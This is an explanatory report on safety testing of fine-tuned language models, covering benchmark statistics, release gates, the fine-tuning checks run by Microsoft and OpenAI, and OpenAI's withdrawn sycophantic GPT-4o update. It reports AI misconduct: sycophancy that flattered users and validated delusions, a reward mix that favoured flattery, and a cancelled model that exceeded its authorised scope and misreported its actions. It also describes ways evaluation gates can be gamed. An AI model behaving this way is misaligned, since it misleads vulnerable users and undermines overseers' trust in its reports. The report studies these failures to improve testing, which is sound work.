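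The group proposes choosing the training settings by a capability goal first. A company decides what the variant is for, picks the checkpoint that performs best at that task on held-out examples, and then measures that checkpoint's safety. Otherwise a researcher can get many different safety results by varying the adapter size or the number of passes, and nobody knows which describes a model anyone would deploy. The table shows some of the checkpoints the group selected this way.

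| Model and training task | Accuracy on the task | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, yes/no reading questions | 42.1% → 87.3% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science with reasoning | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |

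Much of the apparent collapse in safety in the last row may be measurement error. The multiple-choice task had taught the models to answer with a single letter, and they did the same when asked for something harmful. In one such Qwen3-4B checkpoint, the researchers found that Llama Guard had labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A damaged model can therefore look dangerous as well as safe. The group recommends measuring perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity is high when a second language model assigns the text a low probability. The group also suggests rewriting the harmful prompts in the format of the variant's own task. That seems right for a model that only picks from a list, because such a model would do harm by choosing the harmful option.

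The choice of benchmark changed the conclusion too. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B produced fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on 500 prompts from BeaverTails. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two judges sometimes disagreed about the direction of change between the first pass and the last.

Setting a capability goal also shows how much capability a safety fix removes. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a finished adapter to protect the model's safety training, cut the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B's maths variant from 6.9% to 2.5% at its safest setting, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. A setting chosen for accuracy gave a much better balance, with 3.2% harmful answers and 67.8% accuracy.

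The approach needs a task with checkable answers. The group couldn't set such a goal for Alpaca, and a company tuning a customer-service assistant would have to create one, such as the share of past complaints the assistant resolves correctly. The study also left out the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, one of its four collections, so it can't show whether the safer Qwen variants had become more careful or just refused more prompts of all kinds.

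### How large a difference is noise?

The usual way to treat a benchmark is as a sample from all the harmful prompts it might have contained. Evan Miller of Anthropic sets out the arithmetic for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If a model fulfils a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 440 prompts and a rate of 75%, the standard error is 2.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 79%. Related prompts add to the uncertainty, because six paraphrases of one question carry less information than six separate questions. Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the standard error.

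Comparing two models takes more prompts than most people expect. Suppose the base model complies with 10% of requests and the company wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 13%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model gets its own independent set of prompts, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. SORRY-Bench has a quarter as many prompts.

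Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The number then depends on how many prompts get a different result from the second model. If 5% of prompts change from safe to harmful and 2% change the other way, detecting the same 3-point rise takes about 600 prompts. If 10% become harmful and 7% become safe, it takes nearly 1,500. The benefit of sharing prompts can be large or very small. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning, and its standard errors for shared questions were between 18% and 91% of those for separate ones.

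In Miller's example of a shared test, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. The example's stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. Miller's advice to include at least 1,000 questions in new benchmarks is still reasonable.

False alarms accumulate as a company tests more variants. If it tests 40 variants that are no less safe than their base model, each at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Jerry Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, ran a close version of this check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), comparing 40 model configurations with themselves using two sets of answers from each. On questions about whether the model would seek resources or power for itself,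 the test gave a false alarm for two of the 40.

A company can use a stricter significance threshold for each test. Dividing 5% by 40 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but roughly doubles the number of prompts needed. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) used Holm's correction, which is somewhat less strict, across 21 tests of whether a method for running models faster weakened their refusals. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes paired comparisons and corrections of this kind, so a company doesn't have to program them. Many published scores still lack them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

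### A pass rule that small tests can't satisfy

A gate that blocks a variant only after finding a statistically significant rise rewards bad testing. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. A company using that set with such a gate would release nearly every variant that had become 5 points worse.

The non-inferiority test, from medical statistics, is a better method. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies it to prediction models. The tester sets a margin in advance and assumes that the candidate is worse than the reference by at least that much. The candidate passes only if the data make this assumption implausible. With too few prompts, the uncertainty is large and the candidate fails, so the company has a reason to use enough of them.

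For a release gate, let b be the number of prompts on which the base model was safe and the variant harmful, and c the number that went the other way. The estimated rise is (b − c)/n. The variant passes if

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n < margin

where 1.645 limits the risk of passing a variant that is exactly at the margin to about 5%. With only a handful of changed prompts this formula is too rough, and an exact method is better.

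The hypothetical bank that tested a customer-service adapter allowed a rise of 3 percentage points on any set, and accepted a rise from 2% to 4% on 330 general requests, or from about 7 harmful answers to 13. If 9 prompts had turned harmful and 3 had turned safe, the estimated rise would be 1.8 points but the upper limit would be about 3.5, so the bank would not have shown that its variant was within the margin. With only 100 fraud prompts, the upper limit would exceed the 3-point margin even if the rate stayed the same. It would be 3.3 points if 2 prompts changed in each direction. The bank would need about 380 fraud prompts to give a variant with an unchanged rate a 90% chance of passing, assuming 2% of prompts changed in each direction.

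Limits for each category also need care for this reason. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts for each of its 44 topics, so one changed answer moves a topic's score by 10 points. Each additional limit also makes a harmless variant more likely to fail at least one. If a variant has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent limits, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten. A company would do better to choose two or three categories that matter for its product and write several hundred prompts for each.

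No formula sets the margin. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues treated changes within 3 points as equivalent to zero, while Kaplan used 5 points as a reference and noted that this had not been fixed before the measurements. A rise of 3 points is a 15% increase when the base model complies with 20% of requests, but an elevenfold increase when it complies with 0.3%, which is why the rule keeps its cap on the variant's own rate. Where the law sets a pass mark, as in China, the company can't choose that cap freely. The company should also measure each new version against the original base model. If it compares each version only with the last, ten releases that each add 2 points will all pass, and the tenth will be 20 points worse than the original.

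Over-refusal needs its own limit. The same formula works if b is the number of harmless prompts that only the variant refused. The company can't average the two results, because a fall in harmful compliance would then offset a rise in refusals of harmless prompts.

### Running the test more than once

Before trusting a 3-point margin, a company should test the base model more than once to see how much its results vary. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unchanged models on 472 prompts at temperature 0, changing only the order of the prompts, and the rate of harmful answers moved by as much as 2.75 points. Small differences in how graphics chips group their calculations can change some answers. Kaplan saw differences of up to about 3 points when the same model ran on different servers. The base model and the variant should therefore be tested on the same machine in the same session.

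Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the noise that comes from the model's randomness. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Erik Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. The verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more above that. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so a benchmark with many borderline prompts will need more repeats than one made up of clearly criminal requests.

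Lowering the temperature to get a steadier score is a mistake if customers will use the model at a higher temperature. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being measured and can even increase the variation between questions. Fraser's team goes further and recommends testing every setting that users can change.

Reasoning is one of those settings. Kaplan trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful and another only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, the two versions declined to seek more power or resources at indistinguishable rates. With reasoning off, the version trained on harmful advice did 30 points worse. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money is therefore releasing a configuration it never tested.

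The rule should state the number of runs beforehand and use the average for each prompt. Otherwise, a bad variant with a 10% chance of passing any one test has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries. A platform's automated check has the same weakness if a customer can resubmit a failed model until it passes. The company should count ten answers to one prompt as one prompt in its sample size.

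### When the judge is wrong

People can't read thousands of answers for every variant, so a model judges them, and its errors affect the score. Larsen had two judges label the same answers from two models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, a kappa of only 0.62. The verdict on Llama's answers changed at least once for 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with the other, so a rate measured with one judge can't be used as a baseline for a rate measured with the other.

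Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if the same judge scores the model before and after the change, which is partly true. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A real rise from 10% to 20% then appears as a rise from 13.5% to 22%, which is somewhat too small but in the right direction. The argument fails if fine-tuning alters the kind of answers the judge reads. If the variant starts replying in single letters and the judge now flags 20% of safe answers, the reported rate goes from 13.5% to 27% even though the true rate is still 10%. Vishnubhotla's group found this kind of error, which is most likely when training has changed the format of the answers.

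Human checks can focus on the prompts that decide the result. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two people label 587 answers without knowing which version of the model had produced them. For two models, these included both answers to every prompt on which the judge's verdict had changed under a jailbreak. For one model, the rise was 18.4 points with the judge's labels and 13.6 with the human labels. The judge had therefore overstated a real effect by about a third, enough to reverse a decision near the margin.

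The bank would have only a dozen changed prompts to read in its general test. It should also read a random sample of the unchanged ones, because if the judge misses the same harmful answer from both models, that prompt will be counted as unchanged. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Canada, also calls for using the same grader across versions and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but this advice applies to refusal tests too.

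### Why the next training run needs its own test

All these measures make a company more certain about one checkpoint without reducing the variation between training runs. If the bank tests its adapter on 10,000 prompts, ten times each, it will know that adapter's compliance rate very precisely, but it won't have measured how much the rate would change if it trained again with another seed.

Measuring how much scores vary between runs requires training several models. Suppose the scores from five runs span 9 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. The 95% prediction interval for a sixth run then extends about 12 points on either side of their average. A single run isn't enough to calculate a standard deviation or this interval.

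The spread may be much smaller for other models and data. Kaplan trained three variants a second time with new seeds, and each pair agreed within the margin of error. For instance, the two Qwen3.5-9B models trained entirely on harmful medical advice fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points. Kaplan's retrained models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, more than Fraser's Llama. But two runs per recipe are too few to establish that seeds hardly matter, and a company can't assume that its own recipe behaves like Kaplan's.

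An approval therefore can't carry over to a new run, or even to another pass through the same data. The two Canadian studies found different effects from further passes. In the first, compliance rose or stayed high, while in the second, safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. If a company trains five models and releases the one with the best score, it should test that one again on prompts it hasn't used, because the best of five scores is partly luck. If it retrains every night on new conversations, the data change along with the seed, so even five earlier runs can't establish that the next model is safe.

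## Microsoft and OpenAI: checks built into fine-tuning services

Microsoft and OpenAI screen the training data that customers submit for fine-tuning, automatically test each finished model for safety, and refuse to serve any model that fails. The customer can't skip the test or choose the pass mark. OpenAI's checks will soon end, though, because it has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and will stop accepting jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027.

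### From upload to deployment on Azure

Foundry is the part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where customers choose, fine-tune and run AI models. Microsoft describes the safety checks that fine-tuned models must pass before release most fully in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a March 2025 document covering GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft called these its most advanced tunable models and added the checks because of the risks that come with them.

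Before training starts, Microsoft's system searches the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories it found, asks for corrected data, and doesn't charge for the job.

If the data pass, Microsoft trains the variant. The system then holds a simulated conversation with the variant and scores the answers for the same four kinds of harm. If the rate of harmful answers is too high in any category, the customer can't deploy the variant. Microsoft names the categories in the failure message and tells the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job. Again, Microsoft doesn't charge the customer, even though it has already done the training.

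Microsoft describes no exemption from these checks and no way to appeal their results. Customers can't change the thresholds. Any special settings they have for content filters, which check prompts and answers while a model is in use, don't affect these checks.

Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the final verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects confidential data, but a company can't find out later whether its variant passed easily or narrowly, or whether successive versions have been getting closer to the limit.

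To score the variant, Microsoft uses what it calls Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics. In a transparency note on Foundry's safety evaluations, Microsoft explains how the tools that customers can run themselves work, and the gate probably uses something similar. One GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts, and another labels the severity of each answer as very low, low, medium or high. The result is a defect rate:

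defect rate = answers above the chosen severity ÷ all answers tested

Suppose 200 answers include 4 rated high in severity, 6 rated medium and 20 rated low. The defect rate is 5% if only medium and high answers count as defects, and 15% if low ones count too. With a limit of 10%, the variant would pass only under the first definition. Microsoft's account of the gate doesn't state the limit or the lowest severity that counts as a defect.

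The transparency note also lists weaknesses in the metrics. Microsoft compared the judge model's labels with people's and found high agreement on sexual content and self-harm but less on violence and hate. Part of the gap arose because the people and the model used different versions of the labelling guidelines. Microsoft warns that the judge may rate severe violence as low or very low, and that the tools work best in English. The hate metric doesn't cover disability, sexuality or religion. If the gate shares these limits, it could easily miss a variant like the Portuguese Gemma-3-4B, which looked safe only in English.

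Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a newer guide from May 2026, shows that the checks were still running. A customer can pause the training of an OpenAI model, but the resulting checkpoint becomes deployable only after Microsoft has finished its safety evaluations. Ordinary users can train a variant, but only someone with an owner's role can deploy it, which gives the customer a chance to make its own release decision. An owner can give up that chance by switching on automatic deployment, which makes a variant go live as soon as its training job succeeds.

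### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI also screens the training file before training. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the file, and also covers the test data. Once a file has passed, customers can use it in later jobs without delay.

Reusing an approved file doesn't exempt the new variant from testing. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company checks all fine-tuned models, including the snapshot created when a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job. Testing every new variant is right because two runs on the same file can produce variants with different safety scores.

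OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for testing the finished variant, including hate, violence, threats, self-harm, sexual content, illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive data, and "advice or guidance that violates our policies". OpenAI blocks the variant if the failed answers in any one category exceed that category's threshold. The customer can look up the results by category and add training examples to correct the problem. OpenAI points to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, for guidance on those examples.

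| | Microsoft, for OpenAI models on Azure | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before training | Four kinds of harmful content | Breaches of OpenAI's usage policies |
| Test of the finished variant | Simulated conversation, scored for the same four kinds of harm | 13 safety categories |
| Pass rule | Fixed thresholds that customers can't change | A fixed threshold for each category |
| What the customer learns after a failure | Which categories failed | Results by category |

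OpenAI also saves the checkpoints from the last three passes through the training data, and customers can use any of them. Its guide describes a test of "the resulting model" but doesn't specify whether each checkpoint is tested. A customer who prefers an earlier checkpoint, perhaps because the final one has memorised the data, should test it separately, because safety can change from one pass to the next.

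### What customers report

Complaints on the two companies' forums give some idea of how the gates work in practice. They are individual reports, nearly all from people whose fine-tuning jobs had failed, so they can't show how often a gate blocks a safe variant or passes an unsafe one.

A company building a classifier may need text that a data screen rejects. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Azure had stopped a job because of violent content that the classifier needed in its validation file, the examples that a customer sets aside to monitor training. Ayala's organisation already had permission to modify the content filters on deployed models, and Ayala asked whether the training checks could be relaxed too. Nobody had posted an answer, but Microsoft's documentation implies that the training checks can't be relaxed.

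This is a weakness of screening data by its content. A classifier that labels threats must be trained on examples of them, even though it outputs only labels. Testing the finished variant might have shown that it produced nothing violent, but the job never reached that stage. In its overview of fine-tuning, Microsoft suggests GPT-4.1-mini as a starting point for content moderation, which generally needs such examples.

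Several customers' data failed the safety checks even after they had cleaned it with OpenAI's public moderation tool. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes an attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o on Azure with data that included passages from films and television. Azure rejected the data for violence, both before and after Cohen removed the conversations that OpenAI's tool flagged. Cohen called the mismatch "a huge bug", but two companies' tools need not apply the same standard. Cohen's filter was also more lenient than it looks, because the script defines a very strict cut-off of 0.001 but uses only the tool's ordinary yes-or-no flags.

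OpenAI's customers had the same problem. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer found that the public tool flagged almost nothing in a file that OpenAI then rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread from October 2025, a customer described their data as clean, but OpenAI rejected the file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models and accepted it for GPT-3.5. OpenAI may apply stricter rules to its more capable models, as Microsoft did.

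The error message in both threads gives two possible grounds for rejection. The file either contains too many examples that break OpenAI's policies or is designed to produce a model whose answers would break them. A customer who checks examples one at a time could miss the second problem. OpenAI has good reason to look for it, because its moderation tool missed the "obedient persona" examples of 2023. A private screen stricter than the public tool is therefore defensible, but a customer can't tell a well-founded rejection from a mistake.

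Without that information, customers may delete far more than they need to. One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 to get it approved, partly by removing lines that mentioned politics. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples but generally sees improvement with 50 to 100, so the approved file may have been too small to be useful.

The test of the finished variant can also give inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, also from October 2025, a customer was training GPT-4.1-mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing them. After the latest variant failed OpenAI's safety test, the customer retrained on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing variant, using the same seed and settings, but the result also failed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had "rolled out an update" to prevent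 a recurrence and new jobs should work. This points to a fault on OpenAI's side, though random variation could also explain a reversal if the variant was close to a threshold. Customers can't reliably compare results from different months unless the provider identifies which version of the test it used.

A release check also needs a rule for tests that don't finish. The index of OpenAI's developer forum lists a thread, last active in March 2026, whose title describes a job that failed after three retries because of an internal error in an evaluation called "refusals_v3". If the title is accurate, OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model when the test itself breaks down. That is the safer choice, but a customer with a harmless model may have to wait for OpenAI to fix the test.

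Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake report few options. The customer in *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal* wanted to build a personal therapy assistant and found no way to contest the rejection. The rejection may have been correct under OpenAI's rules, since therapy conversations can involve self-harm. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, support encouraged another customer to try again, but a retry with a public research dataset of mostly political tweets produced the same error. In May 2026, thomas11 asked OpenAI in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* to make an exception for a blocked variant or refund the fee. The forum reply directed thomas11 to the support team, whose automated assistant explained that OpenAI had never taken the money because the job had failed.

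### What a pass is worth

These gates test the variant that customers will use, so a pass is much better evidence of safety than a safety report on the base model. The decision also rests with someone outside the project team. Testing the finished model is more valuable than screening the data, because screening can't guarantee a safe variant.

Keeping the test prompts secret prevents a customer from training the variant to refuse those prompts and little else. But it also prevents the customer from checking whether the test has enough prompts to give a reliable result, whether any of them resemble the product's real use, or how often the judge model is wrong.

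The hypothetical bank blocked a variant because its compliance with fraud requests rose by 8 points. Microsoft's check might have approved that variant, because fraud isn't one of the four kinds of harm it covers. OpenAI's "illicit" category probably includes fraud, but most of the category's prompts could be about other illicit activities. If fraud prompts made up a tenth of the category and nothing else changed, the 8-point rise would increase the category's failure rate by only 0.8 points.

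Microsoft and OpenAI both describe fixed limits on harmful answers, with no comparison against the base model. Suppose the limit is 5%, the base model's rate is 0.5% and the fine-tuned variant's is 4.5%. The variant passes, although fine-tuning has made it nine times as likely to give a harmful answer. Neither company mentions a limit on over-refusal, so a variant that refused every request might pass. The customer would notice that quickly, but might not notice a smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests.

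Microsoft doesn't charge Azure customers for training a variant that fails. This is fair to customers whose variants fail by mistake, but it also makes repeated attempts cheap, and Microsoft doesn't mention any limit on them. A company should therefore count its failures before relying on a pass.

The safety evaluation also doesn't run again when the customer changes something other than the weights. Microsoft advises customers to use the same system prompt in deployment as in training, because the model may otherwise behave unexpectedly. But a customer can rewrite the prompt, loosen the content filters if it has permission, or connect the fine-tuned model to a payments system without starting a new training job, which is what would trigger another evaluation.

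Both companies tell customers to run their own evaluations, and the bank's three test sets would be a reasonable start. OpenAI scheduled its product for this, Evals, to shut down on November 30, 2026 and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. Customers need to keep copies of their old prompts and scores to compare a new variant with an old one.

### Which services still test variants

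OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23 as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Since o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, its removal effectively ended that method on the service.

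OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, 2027, along with every variant made from them. A customer who trains a variant on January 5 will normally have nine days to use it. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. A company that moves its task to that model, perhaps using a long prompt instead of training, will have a new system to test, and the old variant's passing result is not evidence that the new system is safe.

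In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a new training option for o4-mini and additional models for grading answers during reinforcement fine-tuning. The May guide also lists open-weight models that customers can fine-tune, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Ministral-3B and Qwen-32B. However, Microsoft's description of its pre-release safety evaluation mentions only OpenAI's models, and only those models can be paused and tested partway through training. Microsoft therefore may not test Llama or Qwen models that companies fine-tune in Foundry.

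Foundry also has a "managed compute" option, in which customers supply the virtual machines for training and hosting. It offers a wider choice of models but none of OpenAI's. A team like Ayala's could train its classifier there on an open-weight model, but would have to set up its own safety check before release. If strict screening pushes customers with unusual but legitimate data towards this option, some of the variants that most need careful testing may get no outside testing.

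Anthropic's models are available in Foundry, but the May guide lists none of them for fine-tuning, and Microsoft warns that it hasn't evaluated even the original models. Microsoft's and OpenAI's practices don't show what Google, Amazon or Anthropic itself does. Before fine-tuning through any of those three, a company should ask whether the provider offers fine-tuning for the model it wants and whether the provider tests the fine-tuned model or only the training data. It should also ask which harms and languages the tests cover, and whether customers can see the scores.

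The weights of OpenAI's models stay with the provider, so every new variant has to go through the safety evaluation. Microsoft lets customers copy a checkpoint to another region or subscription, but only within the same organisation's Azure account. A company that downloads an open-weight variant from a platform can compress it, merge it with another model or train it further, and each of these changes creates a new variant that the platform has never tested.

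## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update: a release that passed its tests

OpenAI also tests its own updates before release. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after good results in its evaluations and in a trial with users. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had trusted the user trial over expert testers who sensed a problem.

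### What changed in training

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and blames too much focus on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Developers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it.

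The April update combined fresher data with changes to the model's use of user feedback and its memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w, the total rewards are

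honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w
flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer receives a higher reward once w exceeds one third, so a modest change to the training recipe, such as raising w from 0.3 to 0.4, can switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it.

### The checks before release

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
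| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed to a user trial |
| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores for an A/B test. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back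 to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disliked HH. A team member said it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but then OpenAI's decision-makers had a more specific warning available than its account suggests.

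OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch" because of the positive signals from users. The Times reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but doesn't name who made the final decision.

### Why the good results meant so little

The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned users who ask for something harmful. A sycophantic model can hurt someone who has made no such request, for example by encouraging an impulsive decision or feeding their anger. More prompts of the existing kinds would not have measured this behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

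The A/B test had a different flaw. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used similar ratings to judge the result. A model trained to win approval would probably do well on that test whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering. The test therefore wasn't independent evidence of quality, and adding more users wouldn't have fixed that.

The expert testers had noticed something the other checks missed, but their unease could not block the release. Commenting on OpenAI's second account, Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. In hindsight, that is clearly right for this update. It is harder to say whether vague unease should always stop a release, because testers may also find something slightly off in updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI's accounts don't report such false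 alarms.

### The rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints and internal data to act, and that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI didn't return to an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A company should therefore test the version it plans to fall back on. If OpenAI had measured HH's sycophancy only against GG's, it would have missed whatever drift had occurred by March.

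The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. The reporters don't attribute these cases to HH, which was in use for only a few days. They describe a longer period in which ChatGPT validated some users' delusions, so withdrawing HH did not end the danger.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its first account, OpenAI promised to steer its models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, strengthen safeguards for honesty, broaden its evaluations, let more users test models before release and give them a choice of personalities. The second account added commitments about the release decision:

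- OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone and even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and give hands-on testing more weight.
- For some releases it would first run an "alpha" phase with volunteers.
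- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a sycophancy test. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its GPT-5 replacement scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These results are good evidence that OpenAI had started measuring the problem, but the card doesn't state what score would block a release. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, they could overstate the improvement, much as user ratings did in April.

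OpenAI partly kept its promise about smaller updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of August 15, 2025 with an update launched on October 3, and includes new tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI published the addendum on October 27, more than three weeks after the launch.

The commercial pressure behind the original decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

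The strongest evidence of change came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about a month before its planned release. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so the company probably gave up something valuable by cancelling it.

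Bad behaviour can now stop an OpenAI release, at least when a test detects it. The cancellation doesn't show whether testers' unease would be enough to stop a release with good scores, which was the situation in April 2025. OpenAI's progress on sycophancy is also hard to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users and on mental health conversations, but no heading for sycophancy in its chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI may test it under another name.

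### Adding judgement to a company's own gate

A company can start by listing the ways its product could fail an honest customer. The hypothetical bank's 330 harmful requests wouldn't reveal a sycophantic adviser. To test for one, the bank could write 200 questions about unwise plans, such as putting all of one's savings into a single share, and ask each in a neutral version and an enthusiastic one, where the customer is excited about the plan. If the base model drops its warning in 4% of the enthusiastic versions and the fine-tuned variant does so in 15%, the training has made the variant more likely to tell customers what they want to hear.

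Hands-on testers should record their judgements before they see any user ratings, and attach the conversations that worried them. If a tester raises a serious objection, the team should pause the release while it writes more prompts like the ones in those conversations and runs them on both the current model and the update. In OpenAI's case, the objection "too eager to validate the user" was specific enough to test this way. If the team can't build a test in time, whoever has the authority to block the release should decide whether to do so and record the reasons.

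Human judgement can also be used to excuse a bad score. GPT-5's main chat model was significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories of forbidden content. In one, sexual exploitation, OpenAI's researchers read the answers and judged the violations to be low in severity. They may have been right, but a company that lets reviewers approve a variant based on reading its answers should also let them block one on that basis.

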